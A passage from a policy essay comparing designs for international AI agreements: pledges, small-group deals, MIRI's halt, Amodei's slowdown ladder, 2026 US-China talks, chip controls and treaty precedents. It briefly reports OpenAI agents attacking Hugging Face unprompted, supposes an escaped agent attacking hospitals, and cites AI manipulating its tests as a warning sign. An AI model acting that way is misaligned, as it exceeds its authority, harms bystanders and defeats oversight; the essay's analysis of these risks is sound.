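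| States that matter | Joint bargaining (w = 1) | Self-set pledges (w = ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 members × 1 = 2 | 2 members × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 members × 2 = 6 | 3 members × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 members × 2 = 6 | 5 members × 1 = 5 |
| 9 or more | 3 members × 2 = 6 | 9 members × 2 = 18 |

Frontier training is close to the top row, where joint bargaining achieves four times as much as self-set pledges. Self-set pledges produce the larger total once six states matter if w is ¼, but only once 25 states matter if w is 1/97, the Paris weight. Harstad (2024) writes in *On International Cooperation* that pledge-and-review is the better choice only if many countries are important to attract and few of them are sure to take part whatever the procedure.

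States that don't train frontier models could still lead those that do to pledge more. In Harstad's 2022 game, every party that benefits from a contribution and can refuse the whole package of pledges adds to the risk of rejection, so contributors offer more when more parties must approve. This is probably the best formal support for giving every state a voice. But it depends on a real veto, and the Paris Agreement gives no state a vote on another's climate pledge. If every state had a veto, the United States and China might also prefer to leave, because they would have to restrain their AI development at the request of members that mostly had none to restrain.

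The top row is a useful guide to AI only if the two states can strike a joint bargain. If they cannot, a pair of weak pledges is an improvement, because it yields a total of 0.5 instead of zero. Weak pledges are also easier to keep. Harstad considers an agreement that collapses for good after one member cheats. Members then comply only if w is at most twice δ, the value they place on the next period relative to the present one. Joint bargaining therefore needs a δ of at least ½, but pledges with a w of ¼ need only ⅛. A government that expects the next year or two to decide the AI race would have a low δ, which favours pledges, provided that the other side can detect cheating.

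Other studies have had mixed results. Eichner and Schopf (2021) compared the two procedures in a related climate model and found that, for a large set of economies, the Kyoto method leaves some countries better off and none worse off. The larger Paris coalition did not make up for the smaller cuts by each member. Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, had people play a simplified version of Harstad's game. Pledge-and-review improved the outcome in every setting, even without uncertainty, where the theory predicts no gain. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the procedure lets people who are willing to cooperate find out, without risk, whether their partners are willing too.

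### What the other states could pledge

This still leaves the main objection to universal pledges for AI, that most would be as empty as the one from Country B, the imaginary state that copied a testing pledge but had nothing to test. In Harstad's terms, such pledges would add members but no states that matter.

The best argument for open pledges is that the number of states that matter depends on what the pledge covers. Only two states have much frontier training to restrain, but every state decides which AI its hospitals, banks and ministries may use. A government could pledge to buy only models that an independent body has tested, or to require such a test before a company uses a model to run a power grid. Palacio's list includes rules of this kind for sensitive sectors. Such a pledge would demand more of a government than a promise to limit training that would never take place, because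 the government might have to pay more, wait longer or do without a useful product.

Like emissions cuts, purchasing pledges also add up. A developer can afford to lose one small market, but each further country that demands a test makes skipping it more expensive. However, if fifty governments set their own pledges and ask for fifty different tests, developers will probably satisfy the largest customers and ignore the rest. The UN advisory body proposes a standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions and tests, which would help if governments copied from it.

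Import and purchasing rules apply to a model only when someone offers it for sale, so they do not cover models that a developer uses internally. They are also hard to enforce against a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Pledges on hosting, such as a promise to let foreign firms train only tested models in local data centres, apply earlier but matter only in the few countries with data centres large enough for frontier training.

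Universal membership is easiest to justify for incident reporting. People use AI almost everywhere, so a serious failure or attack could come to light first in a country that has never trained a large model. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Peru through an unknown flaw in common software. With a prompt report, hospitals elsewhere could close the same hole, and the developer's home government would learn that a safeguard had failed. Such a warning might get lost if it came from a country outside the system.

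The advisory body recommends that states voluntarily share information about significant incidents that stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies. A Paris-style pledge could go further and commit a government to investigate incidents and report them within a fixed number of days. Many governments would need money and training for this. They would also need a shared definition of an incident, because a government that chose its own could exclude embarrassing cases.

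## The case for an agreement among the few states that matter most

Other scholars would start with an agreement among the few states whose conduct largely decides the outcome, and bring in the rest later. They first made this case for climate change, where small groups never replaced the universal talks. The argument fits frontier AI better because so few states can build it.

### The climate argument for small groups

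Moisés Naím, a writer and former Venezuelan trade minister, popularised the idea in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 *Foreign Policy* essay. He thought large negotiations kept failing because too many governments had to agree, so he proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he put that number at about twenty, since the twenty largest polluters produced roughly three-quarters of emissions.

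A small group has an advantage partly because it contains fewer pairs of governments, each with its own disputes. Twenty governments form 190 pairs, while 194 form 18,721. A small group also has fewer members that can veto a text. The UN climate talks work by consensus, so a text can go only as far as the least willing government will accept, as the objectors at Copenhagen showed.

David Victor, an American political scientist, explained in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011) how a small group might also agree on deeper commitments. Each member would say what it was willing to do alone and how much more it would do if the others matched it. Such offers are hard to arrange among nearly two hundred states, most of which have little to give in return. Members would also keep some benefits to themselves to give outsiders a reason to join later. Victor's model was the world trade system, which began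 with 23 countries in 1947.

Robert Falkner, a scholar of international relations, was more doubtful in *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016). He accepted that small groups can improve dialogue between major powers and reward their own members, but he did not expect them to overcome the deeper reasons why large emitters avoid large cuts.

The Copenhagen conference supports his doubt. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the accord in a meeting of their own, including that states would set their own targets. The large emitters did not want binding limits, and meeting without the other states did not change that.

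Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, compares the AI summits with the climate conferences and finds no direct parallel in climate for the concentration of advanced compute. India, Russia and Brazil contribute a good deal to emissions, but he thinks they are unlikely ever to have that kind of weight in AI. Naím's group of twenty would have left out a quarter of emissions, while a group of two would leave out almost no frontier AI training.

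Perlo links the American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol to China's lack of an emissions target, which made American politicians fear for their country's competitiveness. An AI agreement that restrained only one of the two leading states would probably end the same way. Perlo does not propose a two-state deal, and he warns that the AI race raises national security concerns that the dispute over China's status as a developing country did not. Because only a few states can build frontier AI, an agreement would need fewer parties, but they would include the two that trust each other least.

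### How large a self-enforcing agreement can be

No court can force a government to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many states could sustain a treaty on those terms. The states in his model choose how much pollution to cut, but a version with a yes-or-no choice shows the logic with less algebra.

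Suppose that a state's restraint costs it c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Let c be 1 and b be 0.3. A state that restrains itself alone gets 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so no state does. If k states restrain themselves together, each gets kb − c, which is worth having only if

k × b ≥ c

| Members | What each gets | What a member gets by leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 0, because the others stop too | The agreement collapses |
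| 4 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because the other three stop too | Everyone stays |
| 5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.2, because the other four continue | One member leaves |

The stable group size is the smallest k for which k times b is at least c, which here is four. In a group of five, any member would leave, because the other four would still gain from continuing and it could benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. Members of a group of four stay because the agreement would end if any of them left.

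The formula does not include the number of states in the world. Among five frontier powers, an agreement of four produces a total gain of 2.0, which is 80 per cent of the 2.5 possible if all five took part. Among 190 emitters, an agreement of four produces a total gain of 224, about 2 per cent of the possible 10,640.

Larger groups are stable only when each state's restraint does less good. If b is 0.01, it takes 100 members for each to just break even. Barrett reached a similarly discouraging conclusion with his fuller model, in which agreements attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

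A pact between the United States and China alone looks less promising under the formula, because two members need a b of at least 0.5. At 0.3, each would give up 1 for a benefit of 0.6, and the pact would fail unless two more states had some frontier AI to restrain. A two-state agreement therefore depends heavily on what the two governments believe. A government will see a large benefit in restraint on both sides if it fears losing control of AI, but will see mainly the sacrifice if it expects AI to decide the military balance.

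The model also assumes that states are identical. In reality, the United States has far more compute than China, so its departure would do far more damage. An outsider in the model gets only the same benefit as everyone else, but a developer that carried on while its rivals paused might well gain an extra advantage. Finally, the model's members notice at once when somebody leaves. If a member of the group of four could cheat in secret, the other three would continue and the cheat would get 0.9 instead of 0.2. A small agreement therefore needs good verification at least as much as a large one.

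### A halt led by two states

Much of the most detailed design for an agreement led by a few states deals with verification. The design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt progress towards such systems until developers can build them safely, which they think could take decades, and they set out their design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

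Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members. The council could admit other states with significant power or with particular leverage over AI development. They want to keep it small because the rules can adapt to the technology faster when fewer parties have to approve changes. The coalition under the council would include as many countries as possible.

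The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, usually called FLOP. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Developers have already released models that took more operations to train than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the limit.

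Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. In practice, an H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore evade the approval rule for training but would need years to break the ban.

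Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, while the coalition tracked new ones from the factory. At first inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise keep making progress with the compute they were allowed. That restriction looks much harder to enforce than the limits on compute, because a few researchers can develop a new algorithm without a large building full of chips for inspectors to count.

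Under the draft, two states would write the rules but every state would have to follow them, so it is not a pure small-group agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could impose sanctions on those that refused and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

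Scher and colleagues believe that their design would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but they admit that the political will does not exist. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

### Amodei's ladder

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks for a slowdown instead of a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had begun to accelerate the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that during a security evaluation in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.

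His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Developers in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, which is the only step that would create an agreement between the two states that matter most.

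For that step Amodei describes a ladder of possible agreements, which the Associated Press summarises in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026):

- The easiest would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or letting users do so.
- A harder one would require tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
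- Harder still would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

Even the least demanding commitment, a rule against letting users make biological weapons with AI, might require hard bargaining. Neither government wants terrorists to have these weapons, but the rule could restrict China's leading developers considerably because they publish their models' weights. If it covered what people do with altered copies, it could end the release of the most capable open models.

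Amodei also limits how far the democracies should slow down without China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. That lead is probably only three to six months, yet Amodei writes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By his reasoning, the democracies cannot gain all that time unless they extend their lead or reach an agreement with China.

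Amodei proposes both, and they conflict. He wants the United States to withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government was hostile to the plan. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Chinese leaders to act before it became permanent. It also argues that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and supply chains matter too.

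In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei kept both parts of the plan, coordination with China and firm export controls, and rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

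### The talks of 2026

The closest attempt at a two-state agreement began with Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The White House gave the American account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They would also hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

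The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a similar account in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which mentions the incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The clearest difference is in vocabulary. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept using the old term.

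Both sides put the channel and the dialogue in writing, but neither announced a limit on training, a duty to test models or any means of inspecting the other's developers. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wanted the talks to yield an "AI red phone", which the new channel resembles, but also a shared definition of the kind of security threat that would justify slowing down.

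Trump dismissed the idea of closer cooperation almost immediately. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not slow AI down, and compared warnings about its dangers to "hoaxes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". Three days later he added that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He turned instead to a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

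The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

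If it holds, the 2026 military understanding would go further than an earlier one because it covers many more decisions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts that in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the 2026 understanding has no text, so neither side knows what the other thinks it promised. For example, a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds takes part in the decision in some sense, but the two sides may disagree about whether that is enough.

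None of these results clearly reaches even the lowest rung of Amodei's ladder. An incident channel wouldn't restrain anyone's training, but it could still be useful. If an AI agent that escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt call could keep Chinese officials from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

### Two rivals may agree on nothing

Small-group agreements need the consent of every important member, so in a group of two, each member has a veto. In 2026 the United States, which had most of the compute, was less willing than China to make a deal. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi. A deal between the two countries could have gone no further than Trump would accept, which is the same fault Naím found in universal talks.

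American officials have given different reasons for refusing, and an agreement would address only some of them. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the whole objection, a verified Chinese pause would remove it. Trump's objection is that the United States is ahead and should stay there, and no Chinese promise can resolve that. In terms of Barrett's model, he sees a large loss from restraint and, since he calls the dangers a hoax, very little benefit.

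Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a problem for any speed limit that slows China and the United States equally, because it would preserve the gap. He thinks the United States should use the threat of throttling to push China towards a mutual deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that the Chinese government would see any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban only in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Chinese leaders have no comparable experience.

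Some critics, such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose arms control for AI altogether because they think AI could greatly increase a state's power.

Those who still favour a deal disagree about how to get one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs instead of setting a permanent speed limit. These signs might include AI doing much more of the research into new AI or making more skilful attempts to manipulate its tests. If they appeared and safeguards were not keeping up, specified work would slow or stop. Neither government would have to give anything up until the danger was closer, so a sceptical one could sign more easily. However, many of the signs would first appear inside a company's own systems, where the rival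 government cannot see them. Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that it is not worthwhile.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the United States should move first. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined effort to negotiate. If China still raced ahead, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan would test China's intentions directly, but it would use up part of a lead that may be only a few months long, and the current president does not want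 to give up any of it.

The two countries also have reason to act soon. China Focus counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories between them, most with ties to the state, and warns that coordination will become harder as commercial networks grow. In Barrett's terms, newcomers would leave the stable group the same size but put more of the frontier outside it.

### Two rivals may agree at others' expense

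A successful deal could also harm states that had no part in it. In Barrett's model this cannot happen, because restraint benefits everyone, and outsiders the most. In the example above, each of the four members gets 0.2 and each outsider gets 1.2. If the United States and China limited only their own developers' most dangerous work, Kenya or Brazil would become safer and give up little.

An agreement among a few states runs into trouble when its members also write rules for others. Under the MIRI draft, the French campus planned for Mistral would need the coalition's approval to operate, even though France might have no seat on the council that set the thresholds. France would have to accept the rules or face pressure from the two largest powers in AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly divided states into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. India never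 accepted that division and built its own nuclear weapons.

A deal on open-weight models could cause a less visible harm. The American and Chinese governments might agree to stop their developers from publishing the weights of models that could help with cyberattacks. That would make such attacks harder everywhere, but states that cannot train a frontier model would lose their main alternative to buying access from American or Chinese companies. Those companies would gain customers from their governments' safety measure.

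Some proposals are exclusive by design. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) conclude that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI, and suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. Economists call producers a cartel when they restrict supply for their own benefit, and an arrangement that lets a few states hold back a dangerous technology would also let them charge everyone else for access to it.

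But some outsiders have more power than others. The most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands. An agreement that tracks every new chip needs cooperation from both, and Scher and colleagues expect to give council seats to states with such leverage. So the Netherlands could probably bargain for a say in decisions. Kenya, which doesn't train frontier models or make anything their developers need, would have to rely on the members' goodwill.

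## The case for a binding core with wide membership

Under some proposals, the few states with frontier developers would negotiate binding limits among themselves, and many other states would join on lighter terms. Brazil, for example, would promise nothing about training frontier models, but it would report its large data centres, refuse to host untested training runs, and stop its companies from reselling chips to anyone outside the agreement. In return, it would keep its own access to chips and models.

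The other states matter because they have things a defector would need. A defector is a developer or state that continues what the others have agreed to limit, whether or not it joined the agreement. Suppose the United States and China agreed to test every very large training run and to stop any that failed. A developer could avoid the tests by moving to a third country, but it would still need advanced chips, memory to go with them, a site with enough electricity and people who know how to train a model. It needs all of these, so one refusal could stop it if nobody else supplied the missing item. MIRI's draft for a halt led by two states relies on a wider coalition for much the same reason.

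### Chips, machines, memory and people

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment used to produce them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Controls could also be narrow, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

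Taiwan has the strongest position because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals. TSMC now has factories in Arizona too, so the United States should depend less on Taiwan over time. Chipmakers don't always know who their real customers are. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made parts for Huawei's AI processors after an intermediary ordered them.

Taiwan also can't simply sign a UN treaty, because it is not a UN member and China claims it as its own territory. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for getting round this. International inspectors still check Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States, although most countries stopped recognising its government decades ago.

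TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China for years, but Chinese factories still make AI chips with older ones. Refusing to sell new machines also works slowly, because it may prevent a factory from opening several years from now but does nothing about chips that already exist. Withholding spare parts and engineers would hurt an existing factory much sooner.

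A memory shortage would also have quick effects. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of it. But South Korea also depends on its customers. The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026) reports a long-term deal under which SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, will supply $750 billion worth of high-performance semiconductors. The South Korean government could easily refuse to supply a small defector, but with that much trade at stake, it would find it very hard to refuse its largest American customers.

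Researchers are the hardest input to control. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor, took designs for uranium centrifuges to Pakistan, which later built a nuclear bomb. An AI researcher can carry a good training method in their head, and few democracies would forbid them to emigrate. Paying people to stay is more practical. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union and Japan funded a centre in Moscow that gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work, partly to keep them from selling their skills elsewhere. A similar programme for AI researchers would be expensive, because they already earn far more than those scientists did.

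Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon goes out of date, so a company that can't buy new ones falls behind. This is true only while everyone else keeps racing. If the core states had agreed to limit training, the frontier would move more slowly and a defector's old chips would stay useful for longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft, in just over three weeks. Cutting off new chips would not prevent that run, so an agreement would also have to account for the chips already in use.

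Belfield would begin with a registry of chips, built at a minimum from reports by six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later chips might have hardware that confirms their location. A computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply, since a chip moved from Europe to China would take slightly longer to respond. Other chips might stop working without a regularly renewed electronic certificate. These features would give supplier states some control over chips after the sale, but they would take years to develop and would not affect older chips.

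### Data centres abroad

Chinese developers have been able to use American chips they could not legally import by renting them in other countries. The US government restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, says the restriction is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster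 of that size would need about four months to perform as many operations as training DeepSeek-R1 required.

Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading the work over several linked sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

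Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models at release. That lag would grow to about eight months if its successor took half a year to appear, and to about fourteen months if it took a year.

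Anonymous sources are weak evidence for a company's plans, and Moonshot may find more Chinese chips than it expects. But the estimate fits with the American decision to write the rule, since few officials would close a route that nobody needed. Losing overseas compute would slow Moonshot down without stopping it.

This is good evidence that overseas sites matter, but weaker evidence that the host governments matter. Washington was able to impose the rule without their agreement because it controls who may buy the chips. If a data centre in Malaysia used only Huawei chips, the American rule would have much less force, and the Malaysian government would decide who could rent the chips.

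Host governments can also enter a building, demand customer records and prosecute an operator for lying, which Washington can't easily do from abroad. The American rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a chip dealer may know little about who will rent a server two years later. A host that joined the agreement could require operators to identify their customers and report large training runs. Even the lighter terms would cost it some Chinese business.

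### The Montreal Protocol

The closest environmental precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which also began with a product that a few companies made and almost everyone used. The American firm DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The 1987 text required members to freeze production and consumption of the main CFCs at about their 1986 levels, then roughly halve both by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the limits by ten years.

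The protocol could enter into force once at least eleven states had ratified it, provided they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. When it took effect in January 1989, its members accounted for just over 80 per cent. The drafters weighted the rule by consumption rather than production, which gave importing countries some influence and left less power with the few countries that had large chemical companies.

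Trade limits gave outsiders a reason to join. Members first had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could keep trading if the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits on CFCs.

Such a penalty changes the result of Barrett's model, in which a fifth member got 0.5 by staying and 1.2 by leaving, so it left. If leaving also costs it trade worth t, it stays when

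0.5 ≥ 1.2 − t

which means that t must be at least 0.7. With a loss of 0.8, the fifth member would get only 0.4 outside, and the agreement could grow beyond four members. The size of t depends on who is already inside, because a ban on trade with non-members hurts more when the members include all the important suppliers.

The trade limits were not enough to bring in China and India, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the rich members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, with extra money if the two joined. China has similar reasons to hold out on AI, since it can make its own chips, though far fewer than it wants.

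The members could also tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound everyone six months later without new ratification. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure, possibly a faster one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Because better methods keep reducing the compute a given model requires, there are proposals to revise the threshold, at intervals ranging from at least once a year to every couple of months.

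The parallel with ozone fails where companies have no profitable substitute to sell. DuPont came to support controls partly because it expected to sell the chemicals that would replace CFCs. A rule requiring developers to test frontier models somewhat resembles the Montreal Protocol, because they can still sell the models afterwards. But a developer that must stop training larger models has no equally profitable replacement to offer, and its home government may also think that stopping gives up a military advantage.

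The trade limits on CFCs would also be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a company can sell access to a model over the internet, and anyone can copy a file of weights. Members could block payments or forbid hospitals and banks to use an untested foreign model, but they could not keep it out of the country. Smuggling would also be more dangerous, because one smuggled cluster of AI chips might be enough to train a dangerous model, whereas each tonne of black-market CFCs in the 1990s did only a little damage.

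### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was drawn up, only a few states had nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. The other members renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to civilian nuclear power.

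The treaty could not enter into force until three named states, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, had ratified it along with forty others. It took effect in 1970, but France and China did not join until 1992. A binding core can therefore start without all the states that belong in it, though in this case the last two took more than two decades to join.

Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply nuclear material and certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to the material. India exposed gaps in supplier controls in 1974, when it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group generally required a buyer to accept inspections of all its nuclear sites, not just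 those that used imported equipment.

Supplier controls made nuclear programmes slower and more expensive, but Pakistan and North Korea still built weapons. Suppliers also relaxed the controls for political reasons. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection requirement at the urging of the United States, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to civilian technology could reasonably object that India gained access while keeping its weapons.

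The NPT is a poor model for AI in one basic respect, because it puts the strictest limits on the states without nuclear weapons, and a binding core would have to put them on the United States and China. Copying the NPT faithfully would let American and Chinese developers continue, perhaps with a promise to slow down eventually, while forbidding everyone else to start.

Inspecting AI development also differs from inspecting nuclear programs. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and test how far a plant has enriched it. AI inspectors could count chips, but the same chips can be used to forecast the weather or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need to know something about what the chips are being used for. Once a model is trained, someone can copy its weights to a file and take them elsewhere.

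Finally, most countries had no use for a nuclear bomb, and several that might have wanted one had an ally to protect them. Frontier AI, by contrast, is a commercial product as well as a possible weapon. A state that gave up training such systems would want assurance that it could still buy access to them at a fair price. The NPT has never fully settled similar disputes about access, even for nuclear fuel.

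### Four proposals compared

The proposals for AI differ most in which states must join and in what the others lose by staying out.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole jurisdictions. A new international organisation would check whether a state's rules met common standards. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Firms would also need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud companies could refuse service to unlicensed firms.

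The scheme can begin without any particular state, but certification by a few small markets would carry little weight. Scholefield and colleagues think the scheme could give other states a powerful reason to join if the United States and China adopted it. They cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep its certificate while its army trained a dangerous model.

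Belfield's plan uses supplier power most directly. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to a state unless a new international agency had found it compliant with safeguards. Only the few chip-producing states would need to take part. A state that complied later could start buying again, much like the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-members that met its limits.

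Belfield admits that large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the arrangement, and that critics could attack it, like the NPT, as an unfair division between states allowed a technology and states denied it. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, at least at first. Such an agency is easier to set up, but it leaves one of the two states with the most frontier training outside the core.

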